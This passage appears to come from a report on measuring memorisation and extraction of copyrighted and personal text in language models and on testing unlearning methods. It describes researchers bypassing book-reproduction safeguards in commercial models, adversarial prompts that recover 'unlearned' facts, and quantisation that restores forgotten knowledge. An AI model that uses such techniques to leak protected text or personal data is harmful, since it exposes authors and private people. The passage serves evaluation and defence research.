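Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change the chance of producing a whole passage. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, the chance of producing all 50 is about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, it is about 0.005. If p is the chance of producing the passage in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so at 0.9 per token someone would need roughly 134 attempts for an even chance of getting the passage at least once. Longer passages are much harder to get whole. At 0.9 per token, a 100-token passage would come out about once in 38,000 attempts.

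A tester can measure p by running the complete passage through the model once and reading off the probability it gave to each correct token. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and the developer of a closed model can do it too. Customers of a closed model usually can't see the probabilities, so they have to make many attempts and count the successes.

### Near copies

A test for exact matches misses a copy with one word changed, which copyright law would usually treat the same as the original. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count a continuation as a near copy if it is only a few edits away from the original. An edit adds, drops or replaces one token, and the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other is their Levenshtein distance. The risk for a passage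 is the combined probability of all continuations within the chosen distance. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model from Meta had a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact wording. Counting two slightly different versions as well raised the figure to 36 per cent.

There are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, so nobody can check every near copy. The researchers search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original, which gives a minimum for the true risk. With this method they could extract 2.57 per cent of a sample of Wikipedia passages from the open model OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42 per cent when they counted only exact copies. Some passages had no chance of being reproduced exactly but a more than 85 per cent chance of being reproduced almost exactly. A model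 that changes a word here and there could therefore pass an exact-match test.

### Memorised or merely predictable

A match is evidence of memorisation only if the model would have been unlikely to produce the text otherwise. Any capable model can finish a common phrase or repeat a sentence that the user has just typed. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) control for this by running the same test on text that the model cannot have seen. They compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before OLMo 2's training data ended with 5,000 from later entries. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it completed 7.54 per cent of the older passages, against a rate of about 1.84 per cent for unseen text. Ordinary prediction could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and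 0.04 per cent, and the one match among the newer passages turned out to have been in the training data.

Short matches are more informative when the text is hard to predict. If someone knows the area code of a woman's phone number, a random guess at the other seven digits would be right once in ten million times. Seven digits may be only a few tokens, but a model that gives the right number in one of every 10,000 answers does a thousand times better than chance. Proof of memorisation also matters less in data protection than in copyright, because the woman can object to the output however the model produced it.

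### Books in open-weight models

Developers usually report extraction as an average over random passages, but a copyright claim is about one work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. It moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would continue the first half of each window with the second half. It counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, and reported the share of each book that these passages covered.

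Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984*. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, extractable passages covered about 96 per cent of the book. Coverage fell to 91 per cent when counting only passages the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing per attempt, to 75 per cent at a 10 per cent chance, and to 43 per cent at a 50 per cent chance.

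The models had memorised very little of most of the books. No model had memorised more than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v Meta*. Models of similar size also memorised very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Cooper and colleagues chose half of the 200 books deliberately, including many popular ones, so the results do not give a rate for books in general. They conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because a court can infer little about one author's book from the result for another's.

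Short prompts can also miss most of the text a model has memorised. Testing Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts found that it had memorised about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but 800-token prompts raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent. Longer prompts did not produce false alarms on a novel published after training, in which no passage came close to the threshold apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

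These tests supply real text from the book at every step, so they do not prove that someone without a copy could obtain the whole work. The researchers tested this separately for *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words and had it generate the rest from its own output. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

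### Books from commercial models

Outsiders cannot see the token probabilities of commercial models, so *Extracting books from production language models* measures the share of a book that appears in the output, in the right order and nearly word for word. It ignores matching stretches shorter than 100 words to exclude chance resemblances. The researchers tested 13 books on four models in August and September 2025. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards against reproducing books in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok.

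These percentages do not rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. All four models are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current safeguards work.

A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0 per cent recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, more than ten times what *The Nation* quoted from Gerald Ford's memoirs. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the run does not show whether it had memorised the rest. Cost also helps measure how practical extraction is. The run that recovered most of the novel from Gemini cost $2.44, while the one for Claude cost about $120, far more than the price of the book.

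Low totals need similar caution. An early study by Nicholas Carlini and others recovered about 600 memorised examples from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Carlini explains in *privacy copyright and generative models* that the study was about privacy and that the researchers stopped looking once they had proved their point, so the number was not an estimate of how much the model had memorised.

### What probability should matter

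A model's weights can hold a passage that no one could realistically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues distinguish memorisation from extraction by comparing books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the later books had a probability above 10⁻²¹. Anything well above that level is evidence of memorisation, and by the threshold for its own author, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be reasonably sure of extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book exactly, or 18.7 per cent counting near copies.

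A court that accepts the Munich reasoning must decide which of these percentages describes a work that is "reproducibly contained" in a model. The smaller ones seem more relevant, because a passage that nobody could obtain before the end of the universe is not reproducible in any practical sense. The 0.1 per cent threshold in the study of open-weight models is a scientific standard, chosen to avoid false positives, and Cooper and colleagues say the law may need a different one. One success in 1,000 attempts is rare for a single user, but if a million people each sent the right prompt once, about 1,000 of them would receive the passage.

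The same probability can also be more serious for personal data than for a book. Someone can find the one correct phone number among 1,000 candidates by calling them, but can't tell which of 1,000 versions of a novel's next paragraph is genuine without a copy of the book. Hayes and colleagues decline to set a universal threshold for this reason. They suggest that a developer might accept easy extraction of generic phrases but not of personal information, and might limit how many queries each user can make. The developer of an open-weight model can't set such a limit.

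Someone with access to the weights can also search systematically for likely continuations. Cooper and colleagues found that such a search can often produce a near copy of a passage in one run, even if random sampling would produce the exact passage only once in 1,000 attempts. Readers can therefore interpret a probability only if they know the type of access, the kind of prompt and the number of attempts.

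GEMA's case against Suno shows why the number of attempts matters. The society used 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and got 352 recordings. If only one recording in 500 matched the melody on average, GEMA would have had about an even chance of finding at least one match. A court would therefore learn much more from the number of matches among the 352 than from the closest match. The best evidence in a dispute about outputs is how often the work appears in ordinary use, while in a dispute about weights it is how often a determined person can extract the work within a stated number of attempts.

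### Question answering and overlap scores

A model that never repeats a sentence may still reveal everything in it. The simplest test for this is to ask the model questions whose answers are in the targeted material and measure the share it answers correctly. For the woman's phone number, the tester should ask in many wordings, including some that describe her without naming her, and should also give the number and ask whose it is.

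If removal is the goal, this share does not need to fall to zero, because a retrained model may know some of the answers from other sources. The tester should compare the score with the retrained model's, or at least with scores on similar questions about material the model has never seen. If the goal is suppression, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score.

Many researchers score answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark, use it both for continuations of a passage and for answers to questions. The program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the reference text to get recall, and by the length of the model's answer to get precision.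 The final score combines the two:

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A low ROUGE-L score cannot show that a model has lost a fact. Suppose the reference text is "She moved to Leeds in May after losing her job", and the model answers, "Sacked from her job that spring, she relocated to Leeds." Each sentence has ten words, and the longest sequence they share in the same order is "she", "to", "Leeds". Precision and recall are both 3/10, so the score is 0.3, although the answer reveals almost everything. If the model instead answers, "She moved to Leeds in May after losing her dog", nine words match and the score is 0.9, although the answer gets the reason wrong.

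ROUGE-L is better suited to copyright claims about wording, where a high score on a long passage is a warning sign. It also works reasonably well for facts when the answer is a name or a number, because there are few other ways to write it. It can be seriously misleading for technical know-how, since instructions work just as well in different words. Results with WMDP's multiple-choice questions suggest that even a correct answer to a technical question is only weak evidence of uplift.

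Human graders, or a second language model, can compare meanings instead. A grading model can check thousands of answers at low cost, but it makes mistakes, so testers need to compare a sample of its decisions with human ones. Courts are beginning to consider whether to accept such tests as evidence. According to Mealey's *Authors* (2026), authors in a proposed class action in California have opposed an attempt to exclude the evidence of an expert who relied on a language model to test whether an AI model had memorised their styles and works.

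### Copying plot and characters

For fiction, a copyright test also has to detect copying without shared wording. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that GPT-4.1 scored zero for near-verbatim text when researchers tried to extract *A Game of Thrones*. Its output still retold the opening of the novel, in which the young knight Ser Waymar faces pale creatures with swords like ice. The paper reports that all four models often reused plot elements, themes and character names, but the researchers did not measure how often. Judge Stein has ruled that a jury could find a detailed summary of this novel infringing, so a score of zero gives the developer little reassurance.

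The benchmark CopyBench (Chen et al., 2024) measures both literal and non-literal copying. To measure non-literal copying, it gives a model the opening of a published story, asks for an original continuation, and counts the events and characters the continuation shares with the real story. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the amount of memorisation CopyBench finds varies with the specificity of the prompt and the length of the output. A developer could therefore get a lower copying score by asking for shorter stories.

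A court cannot tell from a count of shared events whether copying is unlawful. Two detective stories may both contain a murder, a false suspect and a confession even if neither copied the other. A few distinctive events in the same order could matter more than a dozen common ones. Lemley and Cooper note that US federal appeal circuits can differ in how they test for substantial similarity, so no single score could match the legal test everywhere. Haviv (2026) finds considerable ambiguity about how memorisation in a model relates to copying in law, although some courts have relied heavily on memorisation research. CopyBench is most useful for finding outputs that a lawyer should read and for comparing a model before and after a developer changes it.

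### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. Models usually predict text they were trained on a little better than similar text they have not seen, so the tester sets a threshold and classifies any text that scores above it as training data. Researchers often judge the method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

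After unlearning, the aim is for the forget set to look like text the model has never seen. Lee and colleagues compare the unlearned model's AUC with that of a retrained model:

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5 and the unlearned one 0.8, the result is 0.6, and the unlearned model still predicts the forget set better than unseen text. An AUC of 0.2 gives −0.6, which is also a failure because the model now predicts the forget set much worse than unseen text, so an observer could tell that someone had tried to remove it. This can matter for data protection even if the model reveals nothing else. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

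For large language models, membership inference is usually weak evidence. Most documents appear only a few times among trillions of training tokens, so each has little effect on the model. The test also has to separate this effect from everything else that makes a text easy to predict. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on flaws in how researchers evaluate these tests. If the unseen texts come from a later period than the training texts, for example, a test can score well by detecting dates. Membership itself can be unclear, because natural language is full of quotations, reprints and near copies.

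Suppose a membership inference test flags 60 per cent of training texts and 40 per cent of unseen ones. If a court initially puts the probability that a developer used a book at 50 per cent, a positive result raises it only to 60 per cent. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, Ivan Habernal similarly said in an October 2026 talk that membership inference can provide evidence about a book but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about the original training data. A negative result is also weak evidence, since a text may have been in the dataset without leaving a detectable trace. Extracting a long, distinctive passage is much stronger evidence that the model was trained on that passage or a close copy.

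### Leakage after deletion

A model can complete passages that its developer deleted from the data before training. Liu and colleagues trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences for which a model could reproduce the second half exactly from the first. They found about 150,000 such sequences for the model with 1.6 billion parameters. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40 per cent of them.

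For every remaining sequence that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found near-duplicates in the training data that the deletion had missed. Other sequences were patterns that any model could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. When the researchers also deleted any stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, the share fell to about 1 per cent, and most of what remained was patterns of this kind. The 40 per cent applies only to sequences that the first model could already complete, not to deleted text in general. Many memorised passages are standard text that appears in many versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the deletion experiment on a small OLMo model, gives software licences as a typical example.

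In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including part of a New York Times article, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. After a little further training on the damaged versions, several models could write out an original text they had never seen intact. A search of the training data for long matching strings would have found nothing, so a developer's report of an empty search does not rule out leakage.

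Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to using these results to argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that a model trained on a near-duplicate has seen the content, so completing it is still memorisation. They are right about evidence of copying, since it makes no difference to a publisher whether a model learned a lyric from the official version or from one with a typing error. But the experiments remain a serious problem for removal, because the models still produced the deleted text after retraining from scratch, which is the usual standard for judging removal.

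The image generator CommonCanvas has the same problem with a character. It learned to draw Mickey Mouse from licensed personal photographs, but a photographer who licenses a photograph cannot give away Disney's rights in the character. A check of each picture's licence would find nothing wrong, and a search for copies of Disney's own images could also find nothing. To detect the leak, someone has to generate pictures with the model and check them for Mickey Mouse.

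### Which measures suit which regime

The table lists what each measure can contribute under data protection law, copyright law and safety evaluation. Uplift trials are included for comparison.

| Measure | Data protection | Copyright | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction probability | Useful for a known string, such as a phone number, if the test allows for many attempts | Main measure for lyrics and passages of text | Useful only where exact wording matters, as in a genetic sequence |
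| Share of a work recovered | Rarely relevant | Measures how much of a book or song someone can obtain | Rarely relevant |
| Question answering | Essential, because a fact is personal data in any wording | Correct facts about a work do not count as copying; detailed retellings of fiction may | Quick first screen for knowledge, but weak evidence of uplift |
| ROUGE-L | Adequate for names and numbers, but misses paraphrased facts | Detects close copying of wording, but misses copied plots | Misses instructions in different words |
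| Non-literal copying tests | Not designed for this | Needed for fiction, but cannot decide substantial similarity | Not designed for this |
| Membership inference | Relevant where being in the dataset is itself sensitive, but weak for large models | Weak evidence that a developer trained on a work | Little use, because the source of a capability does not affect its danger |
| Uplift trials | Not relevant | Not relevant | Most direct measure, but slow and expensive |

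## How removal methods work and what tests of them show

A developer can leave documents out of the dataset before training a language model, adjust the model's weights after training, or control its answers during use. Methods applied earlier tend to come closer to removal but cost more, and filtering the dataset does not change a model that has already been trained.

### Filtering the training data

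Training searches for weights, written θ, that make the text in the dataset as probable as possible. If p_θ(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, the training program minimises

training loss = average of −log p_θ(x) over the dataset

Filtering keeps this objective but averages it over the retain set alone. A model trained on perfectly filtered data is the retrained model that defines removal, so the success of this method depends on how accurate the filter is. Liu and colleagues' deletion experiments showed that a model can learn a passage from near-duplicates even after its exact copies are removed.

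Filtering out hazardous material requires judging what a document is about. In the 2025 *Deep Ignorance* experiments, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute used a list of terms to find documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A trained classifier then examined the documents that matched. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

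Some documents will always get past such a filter. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have tried to limit the effect of these mistakes by confining dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights, which the developer can remove after training. Their method, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, updates only those weights when training reaches a text labelled as dangerous. Anthropic (2025) reports that this removed dangerous knowledge better than filtering did, especially when the labels were imperfect.

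A related method, GRAM, adds groups of extra neurons to every layer of the model, one group for each category of dual-use knowledge. During training, text from a category changes only that category's group. From a single training run, the developer could offer the public a model without the virology group and give a verified vaccine laboratory the complete model. Anthropic, which developed GRAM with the research company AE Studio, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any production model. Deleting a group counts as removal to the extent that training kept the knowledge inside it. Switching a group off for some customers is suppression, because the developer still holds the complete weights.

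### Gradient ascent

Methods that adjust an existing model usually minimise a sum of two parts, in the general form that Xu and colleagues give:

total loss = λ₁ × forget loss + λ₂ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on everything else. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to set the balance between the two. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

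Gradient ascent is the simplest. It reverses the sign of the training loss:

forget loss = average of log p_θ(x) over the forget set

Minimising this loss makes the targeted text less and less probable, but the loss has no lowest value. Cutting a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 lowers the loss, and so does cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001, so training keeps reducing the probability long after the model has stopped producing the text. These updates also change weights that the model needs for other things, and it can end up writing nonsense.

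The retain loss limits this damage. It is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities are from the original model's.

Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as a method intended for removal, but note growing doubt about whether it achieves this. The doubt is reasonable because reversing the training objective at the end does not retrace the original training steps. The model learned from the targeted text once or a few times among millions of other updates, and later updates built on what it had learned.

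### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the targeted text as an answer that the model should learn to disfavour. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original. If r is the current probability of a text divided by its original probability,

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that researchers often fix at 0.1. Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, this one has a minimum, zero, which it approaches as r approaches zero.

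Differentiating the formula shows that each NPO update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods are identical. Suppose the probability of each token in a 50-token passage then falls to 40 per cent of its original value. The passage's ratio r is now about 10⁻²⁰, and with β at 0.1 the multiplier is about 0.02. NPO has almost stopped lowering the passage's probability, while gradient ascent would continue at full strength. As β approaches zero the multiplier stays close to 1, which is why *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes gradient ascent as a limiting case of NPO.

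NPO is also intended for removal, but its loss measures only how probable the targeted text is. A model could reach a low loss either by losing the information or by learning not to express it.

### Representation misdirection

Between the prompt and the answer, each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on these. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark, the multiple-choice test of knowledge close to weapons. Its two losses, as Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, set them out, are

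forget loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

Here M(t) is the activation of the model being changed, M₀(t) is the original model's activation, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push along it. The forget loss drives the model's activations on text about dangerous biology towards a meaningless point, while the retain loss keeps its activations on ordinary text where they were.

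RMU changes the weights, but its objective does not include making the model resemble one that was never trained on the dangerous text, so Ren and colleagues class it as suppression. A model never trained on virology would still process a virology question sensibly, even if it got the answer wrong.

### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher model. The student minimises

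distillation loss = average of KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's) over many texts

The teacher can be a model that was not trained on the forget set, or one that a developer has already trained to suppress it. A student that starts from random weights learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so knowledge the teacher never expresses has no obvious way to reach the student. Suppression in the teacher can therefore become close to removal in the student, but this isn't guaranteed, because the teacher's outputs on other subjects may contain clues to the suppressed knowledge.

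Distilling into a new model requires another large training run. Lizzo and Heck note that distillation typically needs auxiliary teachers and outside data, which makes it resource-intensive at scale. Less demanding versions use the existing model as the student instead. One they describe, E2URec, updates only a small number of added parameters, guided by several teachers. It keeps most of the original weights, so it loses the main advantage of training a new model.

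### Filters and altered outputs

An output filter leaves the model alone. It gives each pair of prompt x and answer y a score s(x, y) for how likely it is to contain forbidden content, and the system shows the answer only if

s(x, y) < τ

A lower threshold τ catches more leaks and blocks more harmless answers.

Other methods change the probabilities just before the model chooses a token. One version of Eldan and Russinovich's method for forgetting Harry Potter trains a second copy of the model further on the books. The tokens that this reinforced copy favours more than the original does are likely to come from the books, so the method reduces them:

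new probability = original − α × (reinforced − original)

A developer can also put instructions or misleading examples into the prompt to steer the model away from a subject. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that methods based on prompts or output probabilities remove nothing because the original weights remain, so these methods count as suppression.

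### MUSE and the Harry Potter books

MUSE, the benchmark Lee and colleagues published in July 2024, is useful because it scores wording, facts and traces of training separately. Its results are dated, since they cover eight early methods and models with 7 billion parameters. For one test, the researchers trained a model on the Harry Potter books and articles from a fan wiki, then tried to remove the books and keep the wiki. To make the retrained model, they took the same base model, which had not been trained on the books, and trained it only on the wiki articles.

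The table gives some of the results, with ROUGE-L scores out of 100 for wording and facts. For traces, it gives MUSE's privacy leakage in per cent, which compares the results of a membership inference test on the unlearned and retrained models.

| Model | Wording of the books | Facts from the books | Traces of training | Facts from the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
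| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −25.0 | 0 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent without a retain loss scored perfectly on removing both wording and facts because the model could no longer answer anything. Eldan and Russinovich's method brought verbatim reproduction close to the retrained model's level and preserved most of the model's knowledge of the wiki, but the model also kept nearly all the facts it was meant to lose. That result might satisfy a publisher worried about verbatim copying, but it would be a failure for a private person's data. For a novel, it leaves open the question of detailed retellings.

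A test on BBC news articles showed the same split between wording and facts. NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set cut the score for wording from 58.4 to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8. It cut the score for facts only from 63.9 to 54.6, well above the retrained model's 33.1.

### When forgetting leaves a mark

MUSE calculates the AUC used in its privacy leakage score so that an original model has an AUC near 0 instead of near 1. A negative leakage score therefore means that the unlearned model still predicts the forget set too well, and a positive score means that it predicts the set too poorly.

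The second failure follows from the objectives above. Gradient ascent makes the targeted text as improbable as it can, but a model that never saw a news article would assign it about the same probability as any other article of its kind. On the BBC articles, NPO with ordinary retain training scored 105.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. An observer could identify the targeted articles almost perfectly by looking for text with unusually low probability. With a KL retain loss, NPO scored −95.8, so it had barely reduced the original traces. Plain gradient ascent scored closest to zero, at 5.2, but it had again destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about the articles it was supposed to keep.

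Membership inference usually needs the model's probabilities, which customers of a closed model rarely see. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) found a similar leak using only the model's text answers. From these, the researchers identified the person or thing the model had been made to forget and reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the questions used to make it forget. If this holds for deployed models, an erasure request could expose the name of the person who made it. The usual scores for forgetting did not predict which models would leak this way.

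### Damage to everything else

In the MUSE tests, every method that substantially reduced a model's knowledge of the targeted facts also reduced knowledge it was meant to keep. The damage grew when the researchers increased the text to be forgotten from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and when they processed four removal requests one after another. A developer with a month to answer each erasure request would also have to process requests one after another.

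Standard benchmarks can miss the damage that removal does to a model's other knowledge. Ko, Just, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated questions to look for gaps around the removed material and beyond it. On up to 98.7 per cent of the test cases, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to questions that the original model could answer. That figure is the worst result from a deliberate search for gaps, so it does not predict how often an ordinary user would meet one. Still, a stable average on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that a method removed only its target.

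### TOFU and the model that never knew

A comparison with a retrained model is easiest when researchers control everything the model knows about the subject. TOFU, another benchmark from 2024, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, use a method to remove what it learned about 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, and compare the result with a model trained only on the pairs about the others.

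The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

The ratio is low if a model contains information about the answer. Without that information, the model gives similar probabilities to right and wrong answers, so the ratio is nearer 1. TOFU uses a statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model. The test's p-value is the score, called forget quality. A score near 1 means the test shows no sign of a difference between the two sets of ratios.

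Forget quality matches the definition of removal better than most scores, but it is insensitive on a small forget set. One per cent of TOFU is two authors, or 40 questions. The test sorts the two collections by truth ratio and measures the largest gap between them. A gap of five questions out of 40 gives a score of 0.919, and a gap of six gives 0.765. The score doesn't drop below 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant difference, until the gap reaches 13 questions. With so few questions, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

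### Forgotten or just hidden?

Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested this gap directly, in a study that Microsoft Research introduced in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (30 November 2026). In the full paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues applied six methods to a model with 3 billion parameters that they had trained on TOFU. Two of the methods worked through the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Their forget quality was 0.405 and 0.266 when there were two authors to forget, and at most 0.006 when there were 20. One of these two methods had a nearly constant score over the same range on the measure its own creators had used.

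The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, changed the weights. SimNPO simplifies NPO, and AltPO adds training on plausible alternative answers. On the smallest forget set, SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO each scored 0.919, and RMU scored 0.765. Gupta and colleagues then used a second language model to write adversarial prompts for each of the 40 questions and a third to judge how much of the true answer the prompts recovered. The table shows both results.

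| Method | Forget quality | Adversarial answers judged to leak |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The paper's abstract gives forget quality above 0.91 and recovery of 72.8 to 84.3 per cent in the same sentence, but the highest recovery rate was for RMU, whose forget quality was lower. The three methods with near-perfect forget quality had recovery rates of 72.8 to 75.3 per cent, still only 12 to 15 percentage points below the model before unlearning.

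Some of the answers counted in the 75 per cent were probably guesses, but nobody can tell how many without the rate for a model that never learned about these authors, which the paper doesn't give. The judge counted an answer as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on seven of ten sampled answers, and two of the three mismatches were plausible but wrong answers that it counted as leaks. In the example the paper highlights, the model says that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a stranger could guess from the name.

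Even so, the study makes it hard to take a forget quality of 0.999 to mean that the information is gone. Prompts the researchers class as direct questions produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of cases, so much of the gap between the score and the leaks comes from the score itself, not from clever attacks. A model can still give correct answers when its truth ratios resemble those of a model that never learned the information.

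When Gupta and colleagues translated the plain questions into seven other languages, only 2.95 per cent of answers counted as leaks. They measured this by shared words instead of with the judge, which is a poor test of an answer in another script. The rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so the low overall figure is weak evidence that the model rarely leaks in other languages.

### Postcodes and insurance numbers

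Unlike phone numbers, TOFU's facts are loosely worded and sometimes guessable. Hu and colleagues built a dataset of more exact personal information about 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise the dataset, then tried to remove part of it with five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO.

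After gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, the model typically answered questions about the postcodes it had been trained to forget with nonsense that contained no postcode. An auditor with full access to the weights could still recover up to 97 per cent of them. Guessing cannot explain this, because a postcode of three letters and three digits has more than 17 million possible values, and knowing one person's postcode doesn't help to guess another's. Hu and colleagues found similar recovery after other methods, and regard their figures as underestimates because their recovery techniques were simple.

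The audit assumed the most favourable conditions for recovery. The auditor knew how the developer had unlearned the data and which questions it had targeted, and the researchers had trained the model to memorise every record. A real phone number that appears on three web pages may be much harder to recover. But for an open-weight model, the EDPB asks whether the likelihood of extraction by someone with direct access is insignificant, and a method that fails a simple audit this badly cannot support that claim. With a closed model, the woman who wants her number erased would be protected from ordinary users, but not from a thief who had copied the weights.

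### What compression brings back

Developers commonly compress a model before deploying it, to save memory and computation. One common form rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values, so that it fits in four bits. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculate that in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 the narrowest gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084. Gradient-based unlearning spreads its effect over billions of weights and typically changes each by around 0.000001, so the rounding erases most of these changes.

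They cite an earlier study, from 2025, which reported that compression brought back up to 83 per cent of the forgotten information. Their own tests on hazardous biology showed a milder effect, with accuracy after compression rising by up to five percentage points according to the paper's abstract and by six to seven according to its introduction. Some of the unlearning must have survived, because all the knowledge would have returned if rounding had cancelled every change. Perhaps it survived through weights that were already close to a rounding boundary. The methods that held up best had mostly changed very little to begin with. Across 94 experiments, the preference-based methods and those designed to protect retained knowledge lowered accuracy on the forget set by an average of 1.6 points.

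Sadhu and colleagues propose focusing the changes on the parts of the model most responsible for the targeted answers, about 3 per cent of the weights, and making each change large enough that rounding does not erase it. With this method, compression lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further four points.

Hu and colleagues got a different result for private information, where compression alone did not bring back the forgotten postcodes and numbers to any significant extent. One plausible reason is that a faint trace of knowledge can be enough to pick the right answer from four options, while reproducing a postcode requires six correct characters in a row. Multiple-choice tests therefore do not show whether a method works on phone numbers, or vice versa.

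### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

RMU did well in Li and colleagues' 2024 tests on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. It cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by only one percentage point.
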